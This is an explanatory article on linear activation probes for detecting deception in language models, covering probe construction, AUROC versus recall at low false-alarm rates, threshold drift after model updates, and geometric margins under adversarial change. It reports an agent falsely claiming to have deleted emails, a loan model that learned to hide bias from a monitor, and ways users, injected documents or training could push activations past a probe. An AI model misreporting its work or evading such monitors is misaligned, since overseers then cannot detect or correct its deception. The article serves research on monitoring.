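# Linear probes for deception detection under adversarially chosen inputs

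## Linear probes, deception and the adversary

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and returns a score for some property, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a response is deceptive. Researchers first used probes to study what information a network carries, and have more recently used them to monitor language models. One reason is that probes can approach the accuracy of much larger monitors while being orders of magnitude cheaper to run, according to *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025). Another is that a model's output may look benign when the reasoning that produced it does not. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety group Apollo Research, therefore looked for deception in the activations.

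### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of d numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). In the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, d was 512. In current models, it is several thousand.

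Each layer changes a token's vector in two main steps. An attention step computes a weighted sum over the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, with larger weights on the more relevant ones. A feedforward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, so each token has one running vector, called the residual stream, that accumulates the outputs of successive layers. An activation, written h, is this vector at one layer for one token.

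Attention lets a word's vector draw only on the text up to that word. In the textbook's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" can draw on "chicken" and "road" but not on whatever word comes next. The activations over a model's reply therefore depend on all the text before them, including the developer's system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the user's message and any document the model has loaded. Changing any of this text can change h.

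### How researchers build a probe

A linear probe scores an activation h as w·h + b. The vector w holds one weight for each of the d coordinates of h, and b is a constant. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

To find w, researchers need contrasting examples. Apollo Research's method, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step, uses the same factual statement twice, once after a prompt asking the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt asking it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers feed in the statement as if the model had written it, record the activations at one layer, and discard the last five tokens. The remaining text, such as "The blue whale is the...", is not yet true or false. Only the instruction differs between the two classes,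 so the probe has to pick up some trace of it.

The next step is to fit the probe. Logistic regression models the probability of the deceptive label as σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. It adjusts w and b to match the predicted probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The alternative is to set w to the difference of class means, w = μ_deceptive − μ_honest, which requires no optimisation.

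Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that these two methods can choose different directions from the same data. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Deception adds 1 to the first coordinate and honesty subtracts 1, while an unrelated feature, such as formality, adds 3 to both coordinates or subtracts 3 from both. The deceptive examples are then at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and the honest ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction of deception, but with a cutoff at zero it misclassifies two of the four points because formality changes the first coordinate more than deception does. Logistic regression tends towards (1, −1), which cancels formality and separates all four points but is no longer the direction of deception. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on true and false statements, the two kinds of probe were about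 equally accurate, but the difference-of-means directions had more causal influence on the model's outputs. Good accuracy therefore does not establish which direction in the model a probe has found.

The choice of direction starts to matter once the data change. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic probe on role-play scenarios, using activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking). On a dataset of deliberate underperformance, the probe reached only 0.606. A probe trained on that dataset reached 0.869, so the layer's activations contained the information, but training on role-play data had produced a direction that missed it.

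Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. The figure for layers covers only layers 20, 25 and 31, none of which is early in the network. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared depths further apart, one-fifth and two-thirds of the way up a Mistral model, and found that no single depth was best for every kind of lie. Moving to the deeper layer raised a logistic probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on one kind of lie but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on another, where the probe ranked lies below honest answers more often than not.

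Most recipes average over a response's tokens to get the single score a monitor uses. Moustafa and colleagues fit the probe to individual tokens and average over the response when they score it, while Yoo and Skapars average the activations before fitting. Once a linear probe is fixed, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the activations, because the mean of w·h + b over the tokens equals w·(mean of h) + b. This fails if the probe converts each token's score to a probability first. Averaging can hide a short lie in a long honest answer. If 10 tokens of a 200-token reply score +4 and the other 190 score −1, the mean is −0.75.

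The last step is to set a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) follow Apollo's method of scoring the model's answers to harmless requests from the public Alpaca dataset and setting the threshold so that 1% of those answers trigger the probe. They also found a discrepancy in Apollo's released threshold code, and correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in their replication by more than 20 percentage points.

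### False statements, knowing falsehoods and deception

A model whose training data ended last year will make some false statements about this year's events, and its activations need not contain any sign of the error. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind paper, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) do not expect a detector to notice such mistakes.

A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model believes to be false. The term comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, who accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

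- the context clearly establishes it, as when a tool has just returned the fact;
- the model says it once researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise;
- the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

They call a falsehood contextual when the context shows that it is false. Otherwise it is introspective, like a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, and nobody can label it from the transcript alone.

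The second ground is the weakest. It assumes that a belief survives a change of prompt, and Smith and colleagues give a case where it may not. They told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They interpret this to mean that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was sincere, and labelling it a lie would be wrong.

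Deception also requires intent. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The traditional philosophical definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires that the attempt succeed. That condition is unsuitable for a monitor, which should flag failed attempts too. The encyclopedia's examples show that falsehood, lying and deception don't always occur together. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery to look for his comrade, sure that the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there. In another example, Mary is asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She replies truthfully that he has been ill for a fortnight, although she had a date with him the night before.

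| Case | False? | Believed false? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a fact that has gone out of date | yes | no | no |
| A character gives a false alibi in a story the user asked for | yes | yes | no |
| The prisoner names the cemetery | no | yes | yes |
| Mary mentions the illness | no | no | yes |

The story character is a debatable entry, because some would say that fiction asserts nothing. Mary's reply is a problem for people who build detectors, because it is true but misleading. Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of knowing falsehoods could stand in for a deception detector, since a deceiver must be able to assert what it believes is false. But such a detector would find nothing in a reply like Mary's, at least until somebody asked a direct follow-up question, which is how Smith and colleagues imagine using it.

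A model's intent is also hard to establish. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The wrong answers mislead Alice, but they are more likely a conditioned response than an attempt to make her believe anything.

Most deception probes are not trained on confirmed cases of deception, and a "deceptive" training example is usually just one that carries that label. Marks and Tegmark trained theirs on plain statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", labelled by factual truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues train on contextual falsehoods and deliberately set intent aside. In the Apollo recipe, the label records which instruction preceded the text. Natarajan and colleagues take this to mean that the probes capture deceptive intent, citing how much the instruction matters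 and how little the facts do. Role-play would explain that evidence equally well, because an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person invites role-play, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a model playing a part intends to mislead anyone. Both the intent and the role-play would come from the prompt, so the share of variation that the prompt explains cannot distinguish them. Natarajan and colleagues also note that these probes often flag fiction and role-play, which somewhat favours the role-play explanation.

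### Who might defeat a probe

The probe's score for a text x is w·h(x; θ) + b, where θ denotes the model's own weights and h is averaged over the reply. An adversary who cannot change w, b or the threshold can still change the score by changing x or θ.

A user who writes the input controls part of x. Such a user might want the model to produce a deceptive message without setting off the alarm, or might want to set off so many false alarms that the operator stops looking. Adversaries differ in how much they know about the model. With white-box access, the adversary has details of the model such as its gradients, which show how each small change to the input would alter the output. With black-box access, as *DeepProv* (2025) uses the term, the adversary can typically only query the system. Under the usual white-box assumption, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*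 (2026) spells out, the adversary has full knowledge of the classifier and its defence but can change only the input, not the training data or the learned weights, and only within a fixed bound. A numerical bound suits images, where a change is a small number added to each pixel. Text has no such obvious unit, so anyone who tests a probe has to specify which edits are allowed.

At the other extreme, a user may make ordinary typing slips without knowing that a probe exists. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examined such slips, which averaged a little over three characters per message, as a source of error in a linear probe.

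The second adversary is a third party who wrote a web page, email or file that the model opens while working for somebody else. This person controls a smaller part of x and usually doesn't see the user's request, the system prompt or the model's reply. The text can still affect the probe because attention carries it into the activations of every later token. This person may still know the probe, too. Cooney and colleagues have released their trained detectors, so if an operator deployed one unchanged, anyone could download its w and b.

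The third adversary is the model itself, and here θ changes. Calling the model an adversary does not imply that it has a plan. If training rewards a model for results and penalises it whenever a monitor flags it, training favours any weights that get the results without being flagged, whether or not the model behaves honestly. Smith and colleagues describe a model that assessed loan applications in a setting where the rewards favoured certain nationalities and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which passed the monitor and kept the bias. They suspect this was a learned reflex rather than a scheme. That monitor read text, but a probe's score can be used in training in the same way, and *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* cites work in which fine-tuning taught models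 to evade some monitors that read activations. The model does not need to know about the probe, because the training signal carries information about what the probe flags. A bound on the size of an edit does not apply either, because training can change the activations for every input at once.

Linear probes separate deceptive from honest responses almost perfectly on test data, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in the evaluations by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. But activation probes fail on inputs an adversary chose to defeat them.

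## What a near-perfect AUROC shows

AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score or doubling every score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

A monitor has to do more than rank, because at some point it must raise an alarm or stay silent. Once the operator has chosen a threshold, several other measures become available:

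- accuracy, the share of all responses that the probe classifies correctly;
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of honest responses that it flags;
- recall, the share of deceptive responses that it flags;
- precision, the share of flagged responses that really are deceptive.

Unlike accuracy and precision, AUROC, recall and the FPR do not depend on how common deception is. This makes them convenient for comparing probes, but an operator also needs to know how common deception is.

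Reporting AUROC can still be reasonable. Bajwa and Poesio use it because no single threshold is comparable across probes built in different ways, and because they think ranking is what matters in monitoring. Moustafa and colleagues use it to test whether the activations separate lies from honest answers at all, and they leave strict limits on false alarms to later work. An operator who has time to read the 50 highest-scoring responses each day also needs only a ranking, but depends on the very top of it, where AUROC places little weight.

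As the threshold falls, both the FPR and recall rise from 0 to 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the FPR. The part of the plot where the FPR is below 1% is one hundredth of its width, so it contributes at most 0.01 to the area. A probe that caught no deception until the FPR reached 1%, and all of it after that, would have an AUROC of 0.99.

### How many alarms are real

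Suppose that a probe's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for honest responses and mean 4 for deceptive ones, both with standard deviation 1. The AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. The difference between their scores is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. One honest score in a hundred exceeds 2.33, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% FPR and catches Φ(4 − 2.33) = 95% of deceptive responses.

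Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. A million responses include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. The probe's accuracy is 99%, which is lower than the 99.99% accuracy of a probe that never raises an alarm.

In general, if a share π of responses is deceptive, precision is

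π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

The table applies this formula to four distances between the two means, always with the threshold at 1% FPR.

| Distance between means | AUROC | Recall | Precision if 1 in 100 is deceptive | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 43% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 49% | 0.9% |

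Catching more deceptive responses barely improves precision in the last column. Even a probe that caught all of them would have a precision of only 1%, because the 1% FPR fixes the number of false alarms. To improve precision, the operator has to raise the threshold. In the example with means 0 and 4, raising it to about 3.87 makes half of the alarms real but lowers recall to 55%.

How often models deceive depends on the model and the task. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models simulated everyday tasks involving email, shopping and similar applications. Each task put the model under pressure, such as a corrupted file, a limit on queries or a notice threatening its future use. A language model then judged whether the agent's report to the user matched the record of what it had done. The share of misleading runs ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini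 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. With the probe from the example, 97% of alarms would be real at Gemini's rate and 63% at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 1.7%. Zhang and colleagues designed these tasks to tempt the models to deceive, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

### Apollo's results and the replications

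Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on two datasets. One contained the paired instructions to be honest or deceptive. The other contained 371 role-play scenarios. In each scenario, the model plays a character with a reason to lie and is asked a question that bears on that reason. The dataset supplies one honest and one deceptive answer to each question. The team then tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic situations, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation.

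Besides the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with its threshold set to flag 1% of answers to harmless chat requests. They nevertheless concluded that such probes are not yet a robust defence against deception.

The AUROCs compare deceptive responses with honest ones from the same kind of situation, while the 1% refers to harmless chat, which is easier to tell apart from deception. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites the original AUROC against harmless chat as above 0.998, with 4% of deceptive responses missed on one dataset. These figures are very close to those in the two-normal example.

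Two teams repeated the role-play test in 2026, and both got lower recall. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, trained a probe on the instruction pairs, read layer 22 of the same Llama model, and set the threshold on 1,000 harmless Alpaca answers. They got an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7%, and write that this matches the original. The AUROC does match the original figure, which Bajwa and Poesio give as 0.964, but the recall is about nine points lower than the original 96%. Cooney and colleagues, who found the discrepancy in Apollo's threshold code, got 96% before correcting it and 73.2% afterwards.

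Some of this spread could be chance. With 1,000 harmless answers, the 1% threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual answers can move it. The true FPR at such a threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. If the scores were roughly normal, that alone would put the recall in Casademunt and colleagues' test between about 80% and 91%. Both 73% and 96% fall outside that range, so differences in method probably matter too. Cooney and colleagues also cite the Apollo team's own warning that small changes, such as reading a different layer, can greatly change recall. The ranking on the role-play data has replicated well, but the original recall is probably too high.

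The result also depends on the model. Bajwa and Poesio used the instruction-pair design on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their probe's AUROC on the role-play data was 0.706.

Casademunt and colleagues then trained probes for two Qwen3 models, choosing the layer and instructions that did best on their evaluation data. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the role-play AUROC was 0.817 and recall at 1% FPR was 90.1%. The 1% FPR is again measured on Alpaca answers, not on the honest role-play answers used for the AUROC. If the threshold also flagged only 1% of the honest role-play answers, the AUROC would be at least 0.901 × 0.99 = 0.89. An AUROC of 0.817 implies that it flags at least 9% of them, so anyone who deployed the probe expecting 1% false alarms would see a much higher rate on role-play requests.

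### High AUROC with low recall

Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes on their agents' transcripts. They could not read the activations of Gemini, a closed model, so they replayed its transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read the activations there. The probes therefore measure how one model represents another's deception, which may differ from how a model represents its own.

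The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. It caught all 37 at a 5% false alarm rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and 7 (18.9%) at 1%. If the scores for the two groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUROC would give a recall of about 71% at a 1% false alarm rate. With only 37 deceptive runs, the probe's true recall at that rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 34%, but even 34% is less than half of 71%.

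The likely explanation is that a few honest passages score higher than most of the deceptive runs. They are too few to lower the AUROC much, but a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms has to be above nearly all of their scores.

Zhang and colleagues measure false alarms per turn but catches per run, and a run averages 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 15% of honest runs would have at least one. But the AUROC could not be as high as 0.979 if more than about 3% of honest runs scored above the threshold, which only 18.9% of deceptive runs reach. So this difference in counting explains little of the low recall.

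A small difference in AUROC can also hide a large difference in detection rate at a low FPR. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with monitors that read an agent's actions as text. In their tests, some agents were told to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's task, and the monitor had to flag the steps that served the hidden one. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of simulated environments and 0.980 in another, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. But at 1% FPR, on the agent where the gap was widest, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor using the model Kimi K3.

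That probe was nonlinear. It combined activations from several layers and included features that measure how those activations vary together across tokens. On two of the three largest agents, the simpler probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of the complex probes'. On the third, Kimi K3, an ensemble of linear probes reached 0.89 and the more complex probes reached 0.98. The advantage over text monitors is therefore evidence about what the activations contain, and only partly about what a single linear probe can extract.

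Hollinsworth and colleagues say that earlier comparisons between probes and monitors without access to activations had mixed results. They cite Parrack and colleagues (2025), among others, who found probes at least as effective, and other work in which access to a model's internals did not help an automated auditor. The case for probes is clearest for introspective falsehoods, which can't be identified from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a denial from a model trained to have a hidden goal with the same denial from a model without the goal. Their most complex probe, a small transformer, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

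### When the model changes and the probe does not

An operator usually sets a threshold once, and the developer may then release a new version of the model. Shire and Kim tested what happens if the operator keeps the old probe and threshold. Their linear probes detect harmful prompts rather than deceptive responses, but the same problem could affect any probe with a fixed threshold.

In the two-normal example, suppose an update adds 1.3 to every score, honest and deceptive alike. The ranking is exactly as before, so the AUROC is still 0.998. But the FPR at the old threshold rises from 1% to 15%. (Moving only the deceptive scores is a different matter, since that does change the ranking.)

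When Shire and Kim moved a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.9170 to 0.9112. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because the probe was flagging far more inputs of every kind. The opposite happened between the first and second releases of the instruction-following version. The false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been and recall dropped from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who checked only the AUROC would have seen no problem in either case, although in the second case the probe was missing most of what it was supposed to catch.

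Across 18 tests, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one, although no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. These failures were much more common in the first group of nine tests, which all updated a base model, than in the second group, which mostly updated models that already followed instructions. The two groups also differed in prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

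A shift in the harmless prompts' average score explains only part of the change in the false alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce each change in that rate from the change in the mean and standard deviation of the scores. In the second group, their estimates came within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, compared with 73.0% when they used the mean alone.

To restore the false alarm rate, the operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resets the threshold so that 1% of them trigger the probe. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it, without new labelled examples. Recall can still be lower than before the update. After the first Mistral update, recall at the restored 1% false alarm rate was 35%, compared with 40% originally. The stored prompts also have to be trustworthy. When the researchers simulated tampering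 with 1% of them, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Inputs outside the sample

Resetting a threshold cannot help if the probe ranks new inputs poorly. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained one probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on each of six datasets and tested each probe on all six. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the dataset a probe was trained on and 0.732 on the others. In 6 of the 30 transfers, the AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe for a smaller Llama model on role-play data, and its AUROC was 0.706 on one set of responses about insider trading and 0.874 on another.

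One of Al Zami and colleagues' tests combines several of these problems. In it, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it does. A probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.936 on this dataset, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca answers. Most of the lies scored above the dataset's honest answers but still below that threshold. The AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because almost all the lies are denials of knowledge and most of the honest answers are not. A rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations.

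The same probe did better with a separate threshold set on each dataset's own honest answers, but when that threshold flagged 1% of those answers, the probe still caught only 32% of lies on average across the datasets. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors this way on four models, and none caught half of the lies on any model.

Cooney and colleagues found a similar drop with the Apollo recipe on Qwen 3.5 27B. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 on a broad collection of prompt-induced lies, but 0.68 when a prompt told the model the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing. At the usual Alpaca threshold, the probe did no better than chance on the second task when honest and deceptive answers were weighted equally.

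These datasets differ from the training data, but nobody chose them to defeat the probe. Testing on more of them would reveal more failures of this kind. A rare failure *within* the test distribution is harder to find, because AUROC is an average over pairs of examples. If one kind of input makes up 1 in 1,000 of the deceptive test cases, and the probe scores all of those below every honest response but ranks everything else correctly, its AUROC is 0.999. Even a probe that caught all 371 deceptive role-play answers could, at 95% confidence, miss up to 0.8% of similar ones.

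A miss rate of 0.8% may be acceptable for an operator whose traffic resembles the test data. But an adversary can send only the kind of input that the probe misses, and the AUROC does not measure how hard such inputs are to find.

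## The margin of a linear probe

Two probes can have the same AUROC while one is much easier to fool. AUROC counts ranking errors but does not measure how close the correct rankings are to being errors. The margin measures this closeness as the distance from an activation to the probe's decision boundary, which is how far the activation would have to move before the probe misclassified the example.

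### Distance to the boundary

Let y be +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. Choose b so that the probe raises an alarm when w·h + b is above zero, which means subtracting the operator's threshold from the b that training produced. The signed margin of an example is

y(w·h + b)/‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

The probe's boundary is where the score w·h + b equals 0, and the shortest path to it from an activation h runs parallel to w. A step of length s along w changes the score by s‖w‖, so the distance to the boundary is |w·h + b|/‖w‖. The margin is y(w·h + b)/‖w‖, where the label y is +1 or −1, so it is positive for a correctly classified example and negative for an error. Doubling w and b doubles every score but leaves every margin the same, so large raw scores are not evidence of large margins.

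The four-point example from Marks and Tegmark shows why it matters how a tester summarises the margins. The deceptive points were at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), the honest ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3), and b was 0.

| Direction of w | Margins of the four points | Mean margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), difference of means | 4, −2, −2, 4 | 1 | −2 |
| (1, −1), logistic regression | 0.71 for each | 0.71 | 0.71 |

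The difference of means has the larger mean margin but misclassifies two points. Whenever there are equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, b cancels out of the mean margin, leaving half of w·(μ_deceptive − μ_honest)/‖w‖. This is at most half the distance between the means, and it reaches that maximum when w points along the difference of means.

Neither summary accounts for an adversary. The worst-case margin is the smallest margin over all the inputs an adversary may submit and all the changes they may make to those inputs. If the adversary could move each of the four points by a distance of 1, the logistic probe's worst-case margin over these points would be 0.71 − 1 = −0.29, even though the probe ranks the unchanged points perfectly.

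Older work uses all of these ideas under different names. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure robustness as the average distance to the boundary. They contrast this with the margin of a support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the smallest distance over the training examples. Their average ignores the labels, so a deceptive example far on the honest side of the boundary would count as robust. A monitor's margin should be signed so that such an example counts as a bad miss.

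Fawzi and colleagues also give an example in which a linear classifier has perfect accuracy but almost no robustness. One class of images contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes without error using brightness alone. As the difference in brightness shrinks, the classifier's accuracy stays at 100%, but the change needed to fool it shrinks towards zero. A quadratic classifier can use the orientation of the line instead, and fooling it takes a clearly visible change. A deception probe could likewise be accurate but easy to fool if its training data contained a faint cue that happened to match the labels.

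### The worst-case loss

Suppose an adversary can add to h any vector δ of length at most ε. This changes the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, with equality when δ is parallel to w. The score can therefore fall by at most ε‖w‖, and the margin by at most ε.

Logistic regression minimises the sum of a loss over the training examples. For one example the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))), which grows as y(w·h + b) falls. The worst δ lowers y(w·h + b) by the full ε‖w‖, so the worst-case loss is

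log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b) + ε‖w‖)).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the equivalent result for an adversary who can change every coordinate by at most ε. In that case, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖. (Their printed formula also multiplies the penalty by y, which is correct only for y = 1.)

The term ε‖w‖ resembles the usual penalty on large weights, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖ or its square to the total loss. But ε‖w‖ is inside the exponential, so its effect depends on the example. If ε‖w‖ = 2, the adversary raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31 on an example with y(w·h + b) = 1, but only from 0.00005 to 0.0003 on one with y(w·h + b) = 10. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the worst-case term can disappear as a classifier becomes confident, while an ordinary penalty keeps shrinking the weights.

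Halving w and b leaves every margin unchanged, so small weights alone don't make a probe robust. A penalty on large weights helps by favouring directions with larger margins, which can reach the same loss with a shorter w. The worst-case loss need not limit the weights, because if every training example has a margin above ε, making w longer brings that loss ever closer to zero.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that adding a penalty of c‖w‖ to the support vector machine's loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·h + b)), gives the same classifier as training against an adversary who may move the training examples by distances that add up to at most c. The result assumes that no linear boundary separates the training data. Every boundary therefore misclassifies at least one example, and the adversary can add exactly c‖w‖ to the loss by moving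 that example the full distance c. No other way of moving the examples adds more.

This is weak protection for a monitor, because all the training examples share the budget. With 1,000 examples and c = 5, the adversary could move one example by 5, or every example by 0.005. A person trying to fool a deployed probe can make a full-sized change to every input. Xu and colleagues note that if each example had its own budget of c, the penalty could be as large as c times the number of examples. They consider separate budgets too conservative for ordinary noise, but they are closer to what a monitor has to withstand.

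Xu and colleagues' assumption that the data are not linearly separable often fails for probes too. A probe with 4,096 weights can separate up to 4,097 points in general position, however they are labelled, so a few hundred averaged responses will usually be separable. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The equivalence also treats all directions of change alike, which Xu and colleagues call assuming a spherical disturbance. They advise studying how the data vary and choosing the penalty to match.

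### Random and adversarial changes in 4,096 dimensions

In an idealised model, a probe can rank almost perfectly and still have small margins. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, so its length is about √4,096 = 64. Suppose also that the class means are 4 apart, and that w has length 1 and points from the honest mean to the deceptive one. The scores then follow the two-normal example, with an AUROC of 0.998 and a 1% FPR threshold at 2.33.

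A deceptive example at its class mean is 4 − 2.33 = 1.67 above the threshold, so a change of that length along w is enough to bring it down to the threshold. This is 2.6% of the activation's length, about the distance the activation would move if it rotated by 1.5°.

A much larger change in a random direction would usually have little effect. Turning an activation of length 64 by 45° moves it a distance of 2 × 64 × sin(22.5°) ≈ 49. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/√d along w, which here is 1/64. A random change of length 49 therefore moves the score by about 0.77, while a change of the same length along w moves it by 49, which is √d = 64 times as much.

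(These figures are for added vectors. A true rotation also has to keep the activation's length fixed. From the deceptive mean, a random 45° rotation would shrink the score by a further 1.2 or so, and the most damaging one would lower it by about 46.)

The table shows what happens to the probe if every deceptive activation changes in the same way and the honest ones stay as they are.

| Change to each deceptive activation | Length | Share of activation's length | AUROC | Recall at the old threshold |
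|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.998 | 95% |
| Random direction | 49 | 77% | 0.994 | 91% |
| Along w, towards the honest side | 1.67 | 2.6% | 0.950 | 50% |
| Along w, towards the honest side | 4 | 6% | 0.5 | 1% |

This probe would seem very robust if it were tested with random noise. Fawzi and colleagues proved that every linear classifier has this gap between its robustness to random noise and its robustness to well-chosen changes. They compared the average distance to the boundary with the length of random noise that changes the classifier's decision at most 1% of the time. With 4,096 dimensions, their bounds imply that the noise can be between about 20 and 44 times as long as that distance, and in the idealised model it is about 28 times as long. They saw the same pattern on images of the handwritten digits 4 and 5, scaled to length 1. A linear classifier with a 7% test error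 tolerated random noise of length 0.97, but a well-chosen change of length 0.08 was enough on average to change its decision. The nearest image of the other digit was typically 0.72 away.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is enough to cause such failures. A common earlier explanation was that deep networks are highly nonlinear. A linear score is a sum over coordinates, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one if each pushes the sum the same way. Their simplest case was a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, in the direction that most favored the wrong digit, the error rate rose to 99%.

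Training with random noise gave little protection against adversarial images. A neural network trained on ordinary digit images misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial ones. Two trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, and one trained on adversarial images misclassified 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise has an expected effect of zero on any fixed weighted sum, so most noisy examples are no harder than the originals.

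Lowering the error rate increases the margin only slowly. In the idealised model, a probe that misses 5% of deceptive examples has a mean margin of 1.6 on them. If it missed one in a million, the mean margin would be 4.8, and at one in a billion it would be 6.0, still under a tenth of the activation's length. A more complicated detector would not help. For normally distributed data, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, among detectors with a given miss rate, a flat boundary leaves the fewest examples within any given distance of an error. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for a synthetic dataset. Its upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error depends only on the error rate, and the neural networks trained in the paper came close to it.

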